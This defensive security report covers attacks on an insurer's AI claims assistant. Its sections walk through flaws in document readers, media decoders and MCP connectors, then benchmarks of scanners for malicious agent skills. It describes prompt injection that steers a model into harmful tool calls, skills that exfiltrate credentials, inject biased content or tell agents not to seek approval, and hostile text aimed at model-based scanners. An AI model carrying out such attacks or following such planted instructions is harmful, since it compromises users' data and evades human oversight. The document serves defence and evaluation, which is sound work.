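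Restricted loaders should handle new attacks better than lists of dangerous functions, because a new malicious file has to work using only permitted functions or exploit a bug in the loader. Ali and Case did not run the weights-only loader or PickleBall on their 41 models, so this expectation is based on how the loaders work and on their results against the 84 older files.

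## Flaws in document readers, media decoders and tool connectors

A malicious pickle file works because the format lets a file call functions. A photograph or an ordinary invoice can't do this, but it can still do harm if the program that opens it has a flaw. For example, a PDF could make a faulty reader copy a password file from the insurer's server into the text it extracts. Tool connectors, meaning MCP servers and the helper programs that link AI applications to them, can fail similarly when they insert an attacker's text into an operating system command.

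Defenders learn about these flaws mostly from advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. An advisory is good evidence that someone could exploit the flaw to do harm, but few advisories establish whether anyone has done so.

### The path of an upload

A file that a customer uploads may go through five steps before the claims assistant's model can use it.

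1. **Type detection:** The application works out what kind of file it has received. The file's name and label come from the sender, so the application has to examine the contents. If it gets the type wrong, it may admit a forbidden file or pass the file to a reader that can't handle it safely.
2. **Unpacking:** The application opens archives, saves email attachments and takes apart Office documents, most of which are zip archives inside. A small archive can expand until it fills the disk, and a file name inside it can point to a folder where the application never meant to write.
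3. **Text extraction:** A reader follows the document's structure to find the text. Several formats let a document refer to other files or web addresses, and a reader that follows these references does so with the server's permissions.
4. **Image decoding:** A decoder turns compressed data into pixels. Many decoders contain code in C or C++, languages in which a programming mistake can let a file overwrite the program's memory and take control of it.
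5. **Indexing:** The application splits the text into passages and stores them for later searches, so earlier mistakes can last. If the reader has copied a password into the text, a search about another customer's claim might return it months later. Hidden instructions to the model also stay in the index until someone deletes them.

Docling, an open-source program that converts documents for AI applications, has had flaws at three of these steps. *CVE-2026-44018*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), covers weak checks in format detection and in the reader for one kind of archive. A malicious archive could expose sensitive files, use up the server's resources or crash the application. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2145* describes a flaw in text extraction from LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers. When a LaTeX document contained commands to insert other files, Docling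 inserted them without checking where they were stored, so the converted document could include the server's passwords. In the image step, Docling's core library accepted references to files on the server and set no limit on the decoded size of embedded images, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44019*. Docling 2.91.0 fixes the first two flaws, and version 2.74.1 of the core library fixes the third.

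### Three flaws in readers and decoders

| Software | Preconditions | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika | The application reads PDFs with a core library from 1.13 to 3.2.1 | Read files, or send requests to internal systems | Core library 3.2.2 |
| Unstructured | The application processes attachments in Outlook messages, using a version before 0.18.18 | Write a file anywhere the application's account can write | Version 0.18.18, or switch off attachment processing |
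| vLLM | The server offers a video model, using a version from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 | Run commands on the server | Version 0.14.1 |

Apache Tika extracts text from many kinds of files, and Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes and document-ingestion pipelines among its uses. A PDF can contain a form written in XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can define an abbreviation that the software reading it replaces with the contents of a file or web address. Tika made these replacements in PDF forms, so an attacker could read sensitive data or trigger requests to internal systems, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54988 Detail* (August 2025). A flaw of this kind doesn't normally run the attacker's code, but the stolen data may include passwords to other systems.

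The August entry named Tika's PDF module. In December, NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* explained that the faulty code was in Tika's core library, so anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable. An insurer that followed the first notice could have spent more than three months believing its server was safe.

Unstructured, a Python library that prepares documents for AI applications, saved attachments from Outlook messages without cleaning their file names. OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026) explains that a name could contain steps leading out of the intended folder, so an attacker could overwrite a scheduled task or a Python package. The server would then run the attacker's code the next time it used that file. The claims assistant could plausibly receive Outlook messages with attachments, because customers may well forward a roofer's email with the invoice.

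The library now removes folder names and control characters from attachment names, and substitutes "unknown" if the name is unusable, according to the code change shown in SemanticDiff's *fix*. The developers also applied the same cleaning to ordinary email files.

vLLM is a program that runs language models on a server and answers requests to them. The attack on it combined two flaws. When someone sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses to make memory bugs harder to use, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) estimates that this leak reduced the attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The second flaw was in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format, which a malicious video could cause to write beyond the memory reserved for it.

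An attacker only had to send the server a link to such a video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default installation has no login, and that an attacker could get past a configured access key through a route that processed the request before checking the key. Servers without a video model were unaffected, so if the insurer used vLLM for its photograph model, it would become vulnerable only if someone added a video model, perhaps to accept customers' videos of their roofs.

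### Commands built from outside text

The converter described earlier built an operating system command from a file name that the model supplied. Two popular connectors had real flaws of this kind in 2025.

The Framelink Figma MCP Server, published as figma-developer-mcp, lets coding agents read designs from the design tool Figma. *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*, by the security firm Imperva, describes a flaw in the server, which had about 600,000 downloads at the time. If the server's first request for a design failed, for example because of a company proxy, it built a command for the download program curl. It pasted the web address and other request details into a line of text and passed it to the shell, the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands. As with the converter, an attacker who could influence that text could add a second command.

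An attacker could reach this code in two ways. By default the server accepted connections from other computers on the network and required no login, so someone on the same public Wi-Fi could call the tool without involving a model. Even if the server accepted only local connections, Imperva explains, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model call the tool with a harmful argument. OSV's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025) mentions only the network route, so a developer who read only that entry might wrongly conclude that a local server was safe.

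The repair took nearly three months. Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025. A public code change exposed the details on 22 July, a partial fix followed on 13 August, and the complete fix, version 0.6.3, came out on 29 September. Attackers could therefore have read about the flaw for almost ten weeks before the complete fix was released. The Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reported a command injection flaw in the same function on 29 December under a separate identifier, so users should install the newest release rather than 0.6.3.

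The second connector, mcp-remote, connects applications that support only local MCP servers to remote ones. If a remote server asks the user to log in, it sends the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check this address properly. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that a malicious server could send an address that ran any command on a user's Windows computer. Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw.

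In this case the harmful text came from the server, not from the model's arguments. It took effect during connection, before the model had picked a tool, so asking a person to approve each tool call would not have helped. Connecting to a trustworthy server without encryption was also risky, because an attacker on the local network could replace the server's reply.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers for such flaws. Its tool first traced whether a model's argument could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without an adequate check. It then ran the server and had a language model write requests to an agent until one caused a visible harmful effect. This confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories. The count covers only command injection, unsafe file paths and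 requests to attacker-chosen addresses, and it excludes tools meant to run any command.

The agents in these trials often rewrote a malicious argument into a harmless one before sending it. Developers can't depend on this, because a harmful argument still reached the server in all 106 cases.

The researchers also compared scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without. Cisco's MCP Scanner, which judged servers from their tool descriptions and settings, found 35 of the flawed servers (27%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the others (25%). VIPER-MCP found 120 and raised no false alarms. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because its own scan had supplied 67 of the flawed servers, but it still found at least 53 of the other 63 (84%). Cisco's low detection rate is unsurprising because a file-conversion tool's description is the same whether or not its code builds the command safely.

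Scanning code doesn't reveal how people deploy it. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026. His tool reported command injection on 38 (9%). That is probably an overestimate, because the tool's findings other than missing authentication total 275, but he judged only 68 flaws worth reporting to maintainers. Some of his confirmations were also indirect. For example, he concluded that one server could reach its cloud provider's internal credential service because a request to that service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, but a failed connection can also be slow.

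Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard login method, though some of these used other kinds of key. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. An attacker can send a harmful argument directly to those servers without needing prompt injection.

### Exploitable and exploited

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates many recorded flaws as "active" if attackers are using them, "poc" if a public demonstration exists, or "none" otherwise. CISA rated the vLLM flaw "none" on 3 February 2026 and the Unstructured flaw "none" the next day, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026).

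These ratings were made within about a day of publication, so they don't reflect what attackers did later. The rating for mcp-remote was already out of date on the day CISA gave it. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists a rating of "none" on 9 July 2025, the same day JFrog published its demonstration.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53967* lists "poc" (proof of concept) for the Figma server. It also gives an EPSS score of 0.0001, meaning an estimated 0.01% chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is a statistical model, and models of this kind probably capture little about attacks on individual developers' laptops.

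The recorded attacks described earlier used none of these flaws. Attackers who can persuade people to install a fake skill have little need to combine two memory bugs in a video decoder. That could change if people become more careful about installing skills, or if AI makes such bugs easier to find and use.

A product can also contain a flawed component without being exploitable. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-54988* explains that the company used Tika's PDF module only for tests when building two of its products and left it out of the released versions. The insurer therefore needs to find out whether an untrusted file can reach the flawed code and whether the option that exposes it is switched on. Severity scores don't cover either point. For example, Unstructured's flaw scored 9.8 out of 10, but an application that ignores attachments is not exposed to it.

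### Limits, patches and isolated readers

The simplest control is to refuse files that the application doesn't need. If the claims assistant accepts only PDFs and common photograph formats, it will never pass a LaTeX file, an Outlook message or a video to a vulnerable reader. The application should check the file type before a large document library examines the file, because Docling's format-detection code was part of the vulnerability. A type limit would not have stopped the attack on Tika, which used a PDF.

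Size limits need to apply to every input path. vLLM normally takes at most 32 frames from a video, but one way of submitting frames bypassed this limit, so a single request could exhaust the server's memory, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026). Limits on unpacked size, nesting depth and processing time matter as much as limits on upload size, since a zip file of a few kilobytes can expand to gigabytes.

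Patching requires a list of what is installed, including components inside other components. The faulty video decoder, for example, was in a library that vLLM used. Skills make this list harder to compile. Jia and colleagues found that 93% of the potentially vulnerable MCP services that skills depended on were reachable only through other dependencies. A Tencent scanner described in Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* can help with the rest of the list. It identifies running services, including vLLM, and compares their versions with more than 1,600 known flaws, so it can't find unreported ones.

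Fixes also take time to pass from one supplier to the next. Red Hat sells products that include vLLM, and NVD added three more Red Hat fix notices to its record of the flaw on 29 June 2026, almost five months after it became public.

Isolation protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. The insurer can run each reader in a separate process with no network access or passwords, give it access only to a folder containing the upload, and delete everything except the extracted text afterwards. A request from Tika to an internal system would fail, and a file written by Unstructured would be deleted with the folder. An attacker who took control of a decoder could reach only one customer's document, unless a second flaw let them escape the process.

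vLLM is harder to isolate, because it decodes media in the same service that holds the model and handles other people's requests. A safer design decodes the media in a separate process and passes on only plain pixels. Isolation doesn't make the extracted text trustworthy, though. It can still contain false figures or a prompt injection.

### Detonating uploads

Detonation suits document readers well because they normally do only a few things. A program that extracts text doesn't need to start another program, write outside its working folder or contact an internal address. The insurer can open each upload on an isolated machine and refuse it if the reader does any of these things, even if it doesn't recognise the attack. This check would probably have revealed the attacks on Tika and Unstructured.

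The trial has to use the same reader, version and settings as the real application. A PDF aimed at Tika may do nothing in Adobe Acrobat, and a Word document with a malicious macro may be harmless in Tika but infect the computer of a claims handler who downloads and opens it. The insurer therefore needs to test uploads in both the assistant's reader and the office programs its staff use.

A malicious file may also trigger its exploit only after the trial. If the assistant already reads each upload in an isolated process, it can reduce this risk by monitoring the real extraction instead of running a separate trial, and discarding the text if anything unexpected happens.

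### Rebuilding documents

Patching can't remove features that a format includes on purpose. In *PDF Features Disclosure*, Müller, Noss and colleagues tested 28 popular PDF programs against attacks that used legitimate features of the PDF standard, not programming errors. At least one attack worked on 26 of the programs. The attacks ranged from tracking who opened a document to running code.

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) removes such features by building a new document from the safe parts of the old one. Benny Czarny, founder of the security company OPSWAT, describes his company's CDR product in *Why AI Frameworks Need Deep CDR™ Technology Now More Than Ever*. The product identifies the file's real type, unpacks every layer inside it, and creates a new file without scripts, macros or hidden components. It doesn't depend on recognising whether the original was malicious.

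Czarny, whose company sells this technology, argues that every AI application that accepts uploads needs it. His opening example is criminals who upload malware inside documents and ask a model to improve it. Rebuilding the documents would not reliably stop them, because visible text would survive, including source code and instructions to the model. For the claims assistant, the main benefit is that a later reader would never receive the original macros, forms or malformed images. Rebuilding also removes legitimate macros, which a roofer's invoice doesn't need.

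The CDR program has to parse the hostile file, so it can have the same kinds of flaws as other readers and should also run in isolation. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* points out that the program also has to support each file format. The insurer must decide whether to refuse files in formats the program doesn't support.

Independent laboratories have tested CDR, although most of the available results concern OPSWAT's product. SE Labs describes its test in *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*. It hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives, and measured how accurately the product removed them. SecureIQLab published *OPSWAT CDR Report Q3 2024* (2024). In September 2026, OPSWAT (2026) announced a 100% result from AV-Comparatives on more than 300 cases across about 50 file types. OPSWAT also reports 100% results from SE Labs and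 SecureIQLab.

The three perfect scores are encouraging, but they cover only the cases the laboratories chose. Even if 300 cases were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%. In one results table OPSWAT published for the SecureIQLab test, the rows for zip bombs, deeply nested archives and files that are valid in two formats at once contain only "NA". These files are the most likely to cause trouble during type detection and unpacking.

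*Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024), a peer-reviewed study of older Word, Excel and PowerPoint formats, reports that its system disarmed "most of the threats" and kept the files usable.

CISA also ran a trial, which CDR vendor Sasa Software describes in *New study from CISA*. Three CDR products used in series reduced risky content in email attachments by more than 98% compared with a scanner that examined files without running them. The trial doesn't show what one product would achieve alone, or how CDR compares with detonation. A drop in risky content is also weaker evidence than a count of attacks stopped, because content counted as risky, such as a macro, can be harmless.

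### Passing arguments as data

Connectors need a different repair, in which the developer starts a program directly with a list of separate arguments instead of composing a shell command. A semicolon in a file name then stays part of the name and does not start a second command. PT Security's *PT-2025-40054* recommends this change for the Figma server, where it means replacing one standard JavaScript function with another.

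Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three common defences they found in MCP servers, because it removes the opportunity for command injection. The second accepts only approved commands, addresses or folders, so it works only if the approved list contains nothing dangerous. The third works out a file's full path and checks that it is inside a permitted folder. The developer has to make this check after any changes to the path, since a later change could lead outside the folder.

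Avoiding the shell isn't always enough. On Mac and Linux, mcp-remote opened the login address without a shell, but a malicious server could still use that address to start programs already on the computer, with less control over what they did. mcp-remote also needed to check that the login address was an ordinary web address. Passing arguments separately doesn't protect a tool that fetches any address it receives. The maintainers of the slow-responding server in Padilla's tests fixed this problem by allowing their tool to contact only approved sites.

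## Benchmarks of scanners for agent skills

Patches and isolated readers protect the insurer from programs that mishandle a hostile file, but a malicious skill can do harm without a flawed program because the agent loads it to follow its instructions. Before the insurer installs a skill for reading repair estimates, someone has to judge whether it is safe, and several companies offer free scanners for this. In most tests published in 2026, the scanners that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones.

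### How a scanner reaches a verdict

A signature service such as VirusTotal compares files with the fingerprints and byte patterns of known malware. A match is strong evidence of malware, so false alarms are rare. But if the harmful part of a skill is a paragraph of English, or a link to a program that nobody has reported, there may be nothing to match.

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's instructions and scripts for patterns common in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Each match raises an alert, usually with a severity, and someone has to choose the number or severity of alerts that marks a skill as malicious. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran a large public collection of malware rules on 140 skills. The 60 harmless skills averaged 106 alerts each, and the 80 malicious ones averaged 60. Longer skills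 probably raise more alerts whatever their purpose. The team used a separate set of skills to choose a threshold of 11 alerts. At that threshold, the rules caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones.

A model-based scanner asks a language model whether the skill looks malicious. AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner mentioned earlier, does this in stages:

1. Ordinary code lists the skill's files and searches them for clues, such as a reference to the folder that holds login keys.
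2. A language model follows up the clues. It can open files inside the skill's folder and decode disguised text, but it cannot run the skill.
3. The model compares what the skill does with what its description promises, and returns "normal", "suspicious" or "malicious".

Unlike a fixed rule, a model can try to judge whether an action suits the skill's task. But models tend to report too much. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant failure of model-based scanners, and many of the paper's instructions to the model are about cases it should not report. These scanners also read text that the attacker wrote, which may include instructions aimed at the scanner. AI-Infra-Guard's developers told Help Net Security that their protection against this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

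### Results on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues ran all three kinds of scanner on MalSkillBench, a set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills that they released in June 2026. The malicious skills include the 703 real attacks described earlier and 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites. The researchers generated the other 3,214 to cover a wider range of attacks.

One benchmark starts from 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place. For each combination, a language model with its safety refusals removed wrote malicious skills, using real harmless skills as cover. The researchers then installed each skill in an isolated container, gave a coding agent an ordinary request that matched the skill's description, and recorded the files, programs and network connections involved. A skill entered the benchmark only if the run produced evidence of the intended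 attack. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed.

This check is strongest for attacks that run code, because they leave traces in the operating system. For attacks made only of instructions, a second language model judged the agent's replies. It accepted a skill if the agent either did what the attacker wanted or noticed the attack and refused. Some of the 1,300 instruction-only skills may therefore be attacks that failed against the test agent. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

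For the harmless group, Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills on ClawHub because a false alarm on one of them would affect the most people. The table gives results for seven of the 12 scanner configurations they tested.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
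| Cisco, with model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Sentry, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 (13.7%) |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Signatures | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

Adding a language model to Sentry's rules more than tripled its recall but raised the number of harmless skills it flagged from 548 to 937. Rules alone can reach high recall if they are broad enough. The scanner SkillScan-Security caught 84% of the malicious skills with rules, but it also flagged 2,542 harmless ones.

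Instruction-only attacks were harder for most scanners to catch. AI-Infra-Guard caught about 99% of the attacks that used code but 74.8% of those that used only instructions. It caught 35.8% of skills with instructions to slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. Legitimate skills also contain instructions about what role to play and how to reply, so the wording alone doesn't reveal much. Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks, which doesn't fit the claim in the MalSkillBench paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection.

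Sentry's scanner used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco's and Tencent's used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so some of Sentry's lead may come from the model rather than the scanner itself.

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for other purposes, such as detecting malicious software packages or prompt injection. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged every skill in the benchmark, both malicious and harmless. GuardDog, which looks for malicious packages, flagged 49 harmless skills and missed about 85% of the malicious ones. Combining these tools with a good skill scanner hardly helped. When the team required Sentry's scanner or AI-Infra-Guard to agree with two of these tools, fewer than 2% of harmless skills were flagged, but recall fell to about 36%.

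### Why the ranking changes on real attacks

VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% on the whole benchmark to 87.9% on the 703 real attacks. Snyk's rises from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. The choice between VirusTotal and AI-Infra-Guard would therefore depend on whether they were tested on the full benchmark or only on real attacks.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the mix of real attacks, most of which deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware attacks but only three of the 33 attacks that stole credentials. Snyk's scanner checks the installation steps and dependencies that a fake prerequisite abuses. AI-Infra-Guard's model had little to examine when a skill contained only a short description and the name of a fake package.

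The type of attack can't be the whole explanation, though. VirusTotal caught 73.3% of the malware-delivery skills in the benchmark, and the real skills account for almost all of that figure, so it must have missed nearly all of the roughly 220 generated ones. It probably recognised the real skills because they came from publicly reported campaigns, and antivirus companies read those reports. The generated skills were new, and some of their links may not have led to real malware.

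87.9% is a fair estimate of how well VirusTotal catches copies of known attacks, but it is probably too high for a new campaign. VirusTotal's recall on malicious skills outside the real sample comes to about 7%.

Part of the ranking stays the same. Cisco's scanner with a model caught 98.2% of the real attacks. The paper's breakdown by behaviour implies that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 92%, so it still ranks ahead of VirusTotal.

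### False alarms among 100,000 skills

Half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, a far higher share than in any registry. If a company scanned 100,000 skills and 160 were malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed, Sentry's full scanner would catch 98.4% of the 160, or about 157. It would also flag 23.4% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 23,400.

Precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends on recall (R), the false-positive rate (F) and the share of skills that are malicious (p):

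precision = R × p / (R × p + F × (1 − p))

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 160) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal, at its recall on the whole benchmark | 35 | 100 | 26% |
| VirusTotal, at its recall on real attacks | 141 | 100 | 58% |

Reviewing Sentry's flags at five minutes each would take nearly 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Reviewing VirusTotal's would take at most 20 hours, but VirusTotal would miss 19 to 125 malicious skills.

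These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- **The malicious share is 0.16%.** If it were 12%, as Koi found on ClawHub during the February campaign, more than a third of Sentry's flags would be correct.
- **The 160 malicious skills resemble those in the benchmark.** VirusTotal's two rows show how much this matters.
- **Harmless skills in the registry trigger alerts as often as popular ones do.** Popular skills may do more, and so raise more alerts, than the average listing.
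- **VirusTotal's four false alarms are typical.** With so few, chance alone could put the true number in a registry of this size anywhere from about 30 to 260. The 4,000 harmless skills had also already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags were less likely to be among them.

If the insurer is considering 20 skills, Sentry's scanner would wrongly flag about five, and an employee can read five folders in an afternoon. A scanner with too many false alarms for a marketplace may still suit a company that installs only a few skills and reads whatever the scanner flags.

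### The effect of the judging model

A model-based scanner's false-positive rate can change greatly depending on the model it uses. Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen released the SkillTrustBench benchmark in June 2026. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), the researchers sampled from 62,652 real skills and inserted attacks into some of the samples to produce 5,520 test cases. They then ran AI-Infra-Guard with nine language models, keeping the rest of the scanner unchanged.

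The false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Recall varied much less, from 94.9% to 99.7%. In the registry of 100,000 skills, Gemini would raise about 1,200 false alarms and GPT-5.5 about 18,600. GPT-5.5 would catch only about four more of the 160 malicious skills.

The public scores come from a small sample of 556 cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 harmless, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. The false-alarm rate of 1.2% therefore represents two cases, and the rate of 18.7% represents 31. Two false alarms in 166 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were as high as 4%. The leaderboard also counts suspicious cases as positives, so its recall doesn't measure malware detection alone. It lists DeepSeek V4 Flash with exactly the scores that Tencent's technical report gives to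 Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one of the two sources has assigned scores to the wrong model.

Tencent made both the scanner and the benchmark and routinely revises the scanner after studying its mistakes, so the scores may overstate the scanner's accuracy. On MalSkillBench, the same scanner with GPT-5.4 mini flagged 15.5% of harmless skills and missed more than one in eight malicious ones.

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that a scanner flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. Help Net Security confused the two when it took a rate of 18.7% to mean that nearly one flag in five would waste somebody's time. In Tencent's test, only about 7% of GPT-5.5's flags were wrong, because 70% of the cases were malicious or suspicious. In the registry of 100,000 skills, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

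### One scanner in several tests

Cisco's scanner appears in several benchmarks, and its results differ widely between them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills from ClawHub. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) combined skills from 13 public sources into a benchmark of 9,740 and tested scanners on three held-out collections.

| Test | Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate |
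|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Rules only, severe alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Rules only, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | With GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 23% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small open model | 85% | 67% |

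The scanners in the first three rows use no language model, and much of the gap between their results probably comes from the alert threshold. Wang, Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if the scanner raised a high or critical alert. They also scanned only the main instruction text, so the scanner could not detect harmful code in separate scripts. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious after a single alert of any severity. In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, counting only critical alerts from one scanner cut its false-positive rate to 0.73% and its recall to 18%, so a vendor could truthfully report very different results for the same scanner depending on the threshold.

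In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, adding a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to Cisco's scanner made it less accurate. The scanner flagged 40 of the 60 harmless skills, up from 33 with its rules alone, and caught five fewer malicious skills.

Some false alarms come from instructions that make a skill safer. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent not to seek approval, and instructions that tighten it. In three of four configurations of Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, between 23% and 29% of the flags fell on instructions that tighten oversight. A skill that tells the agent to ask before deleting anything has to mention deletion, and a crude check may react to that. The researchers also gave the language model that these scanners use a narrower question, about oversight rather than malice. Its F1 score for finding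 the loosening instructions was 0.65, against 0.36 for the best scanner configuration. This suggests that the wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of scanner.

Scanners trained on examples have a different weakness, which is that they can flag many harmless skills from unfamiliar sources. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers that judge a skill by the words in it. When the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On three new collections, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Most of those false alarms came from a single collection, so the rate could be quite different for other sources. But a classifier that has learned how particular authors write can evidently mistake an unfamiliar style for a sign of malice.

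### Adding evidence from a trial run

Truong-Le and colleagues tested whether a language model judges skills better when it also has a record of what happened during a trial. They gave the same system of models four sets of evidence about each of their 140 skills.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule alerts | 28 | 3 |
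| Files and trial record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, rule alerts and trial record | 68 | 5 |

For the trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked through each skill on an isolated machine for up to five minutes. It carried out harmless steps and refused dangerous ones, such as sending off real credentials, but recorded what it had been instructed to do. Unlike the full detonation described earlier, this method doesn't require the payload to run, so it avoids some of detonation's problems, such as an attacker's server that no longer responds. But it depends on the agent reaching the malicious instruction within the time limit.

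The trial record made the largest difference, cutting false alarms from 21 to five and raising the number of malicious skills caught by nine. Rule alerts alone led the model to label far too few skills malicious, and the paper doesn't establish why.

Five false alarms among 60 skills is a rate of 8%, though with so few skills the true rate could be from about 3% to 18%. At the measured rate, scanning the registry of 100,000 skills would still produce more than 8,000 false alarms. The researchers also tuned the system on skills from the same three sources as the test skills, so it may do worse on skills from other sources, as the trained classifiers did.

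The system also needs a lot of computing power and time. It ran on eight data-centre graphics processors, and when the model had only the skill's files, its reasoning took a median of more than five minutes per skill. A registry could use the system only on skills already flagged by a scanner that needs less computing, but it would then miss whatever that scanner missed.

### Program analysis of skills

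A scanner can also trace how data moves through a skill. *From Instructions to Exploits*, published in October 2026, gives the example of a skill for editing presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to always run a "backup" script on the finished file, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. The instruction sounds routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a scanner that examines the instruction and the script separately may pass both.

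The researchers' scanner, called SCS, combines the instructions and the code:

1. **Translation:** A language model rewrites each instruction as simple statements from a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data. "Read the login key and upload it" becomes a read followed by a send that uses the result. Ordinary software checks the statements and returns invalid ones for correction.
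2. **Connection:** SCS analyses the bundled scripts in a similar way and joins everything into one graph, which records the steps that supply data to other steps.
3. **Labelling:** Each piece of data gets a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (untrusted), a sensitivity level from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and a list of the kinds of operation that produced it.
4. **Rules:** Fixed rules look for dangerous combinations, such as data with a sensitivity of 3 or more entering an operation that sends data over the network.

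When a step combines two pieces of data, the result normally inherits the worse label of each kind. If their trust levels are t₁ and t₂, their sensitivities s₁ and s₂, and their operations c₁ and c₂, the result has the labels:

(max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂)

A password is still treated as highly sensitive if a script merges it with harmless text. The language model mainly translates instructions, and it makes a security judgement only when an instruction seems to override the agent's own safety rules. In a check of 400 instructions, five models each translated at least 92.5% correctly.

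The team tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills with the same five models. Recall averaged 95.2% and precision 80.2%. The paper gives no false-positive rate, but its accuracy figures imply about 24%, ranging from 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 29% with GPT-5.4. Tracing where data goes doesn't show whether the user wanted it sent there, so a genuine backup skill could trigger the same rule as the fake one.

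SCS's main advantage over AI-Infra-Guard was consistency across models. The two scanners had almost the same accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell to 61.5% while SCS's was 95.7%. SCS also used about a quarter as many tokens.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a related scanner, MalSkills, but let a language model make more of the final decision. It caught 92 of their 100 malicious skills and flagged five of the 100 harmless ones. Without the model's final judgement, it flagged 49 harmless skills. Without the rules that find sensitive operations in code, it flagged no harmless skills but caught only 27 malicious ones. The rules found most of the sensitive operations, and the model decided whether those operations made sense for the task.

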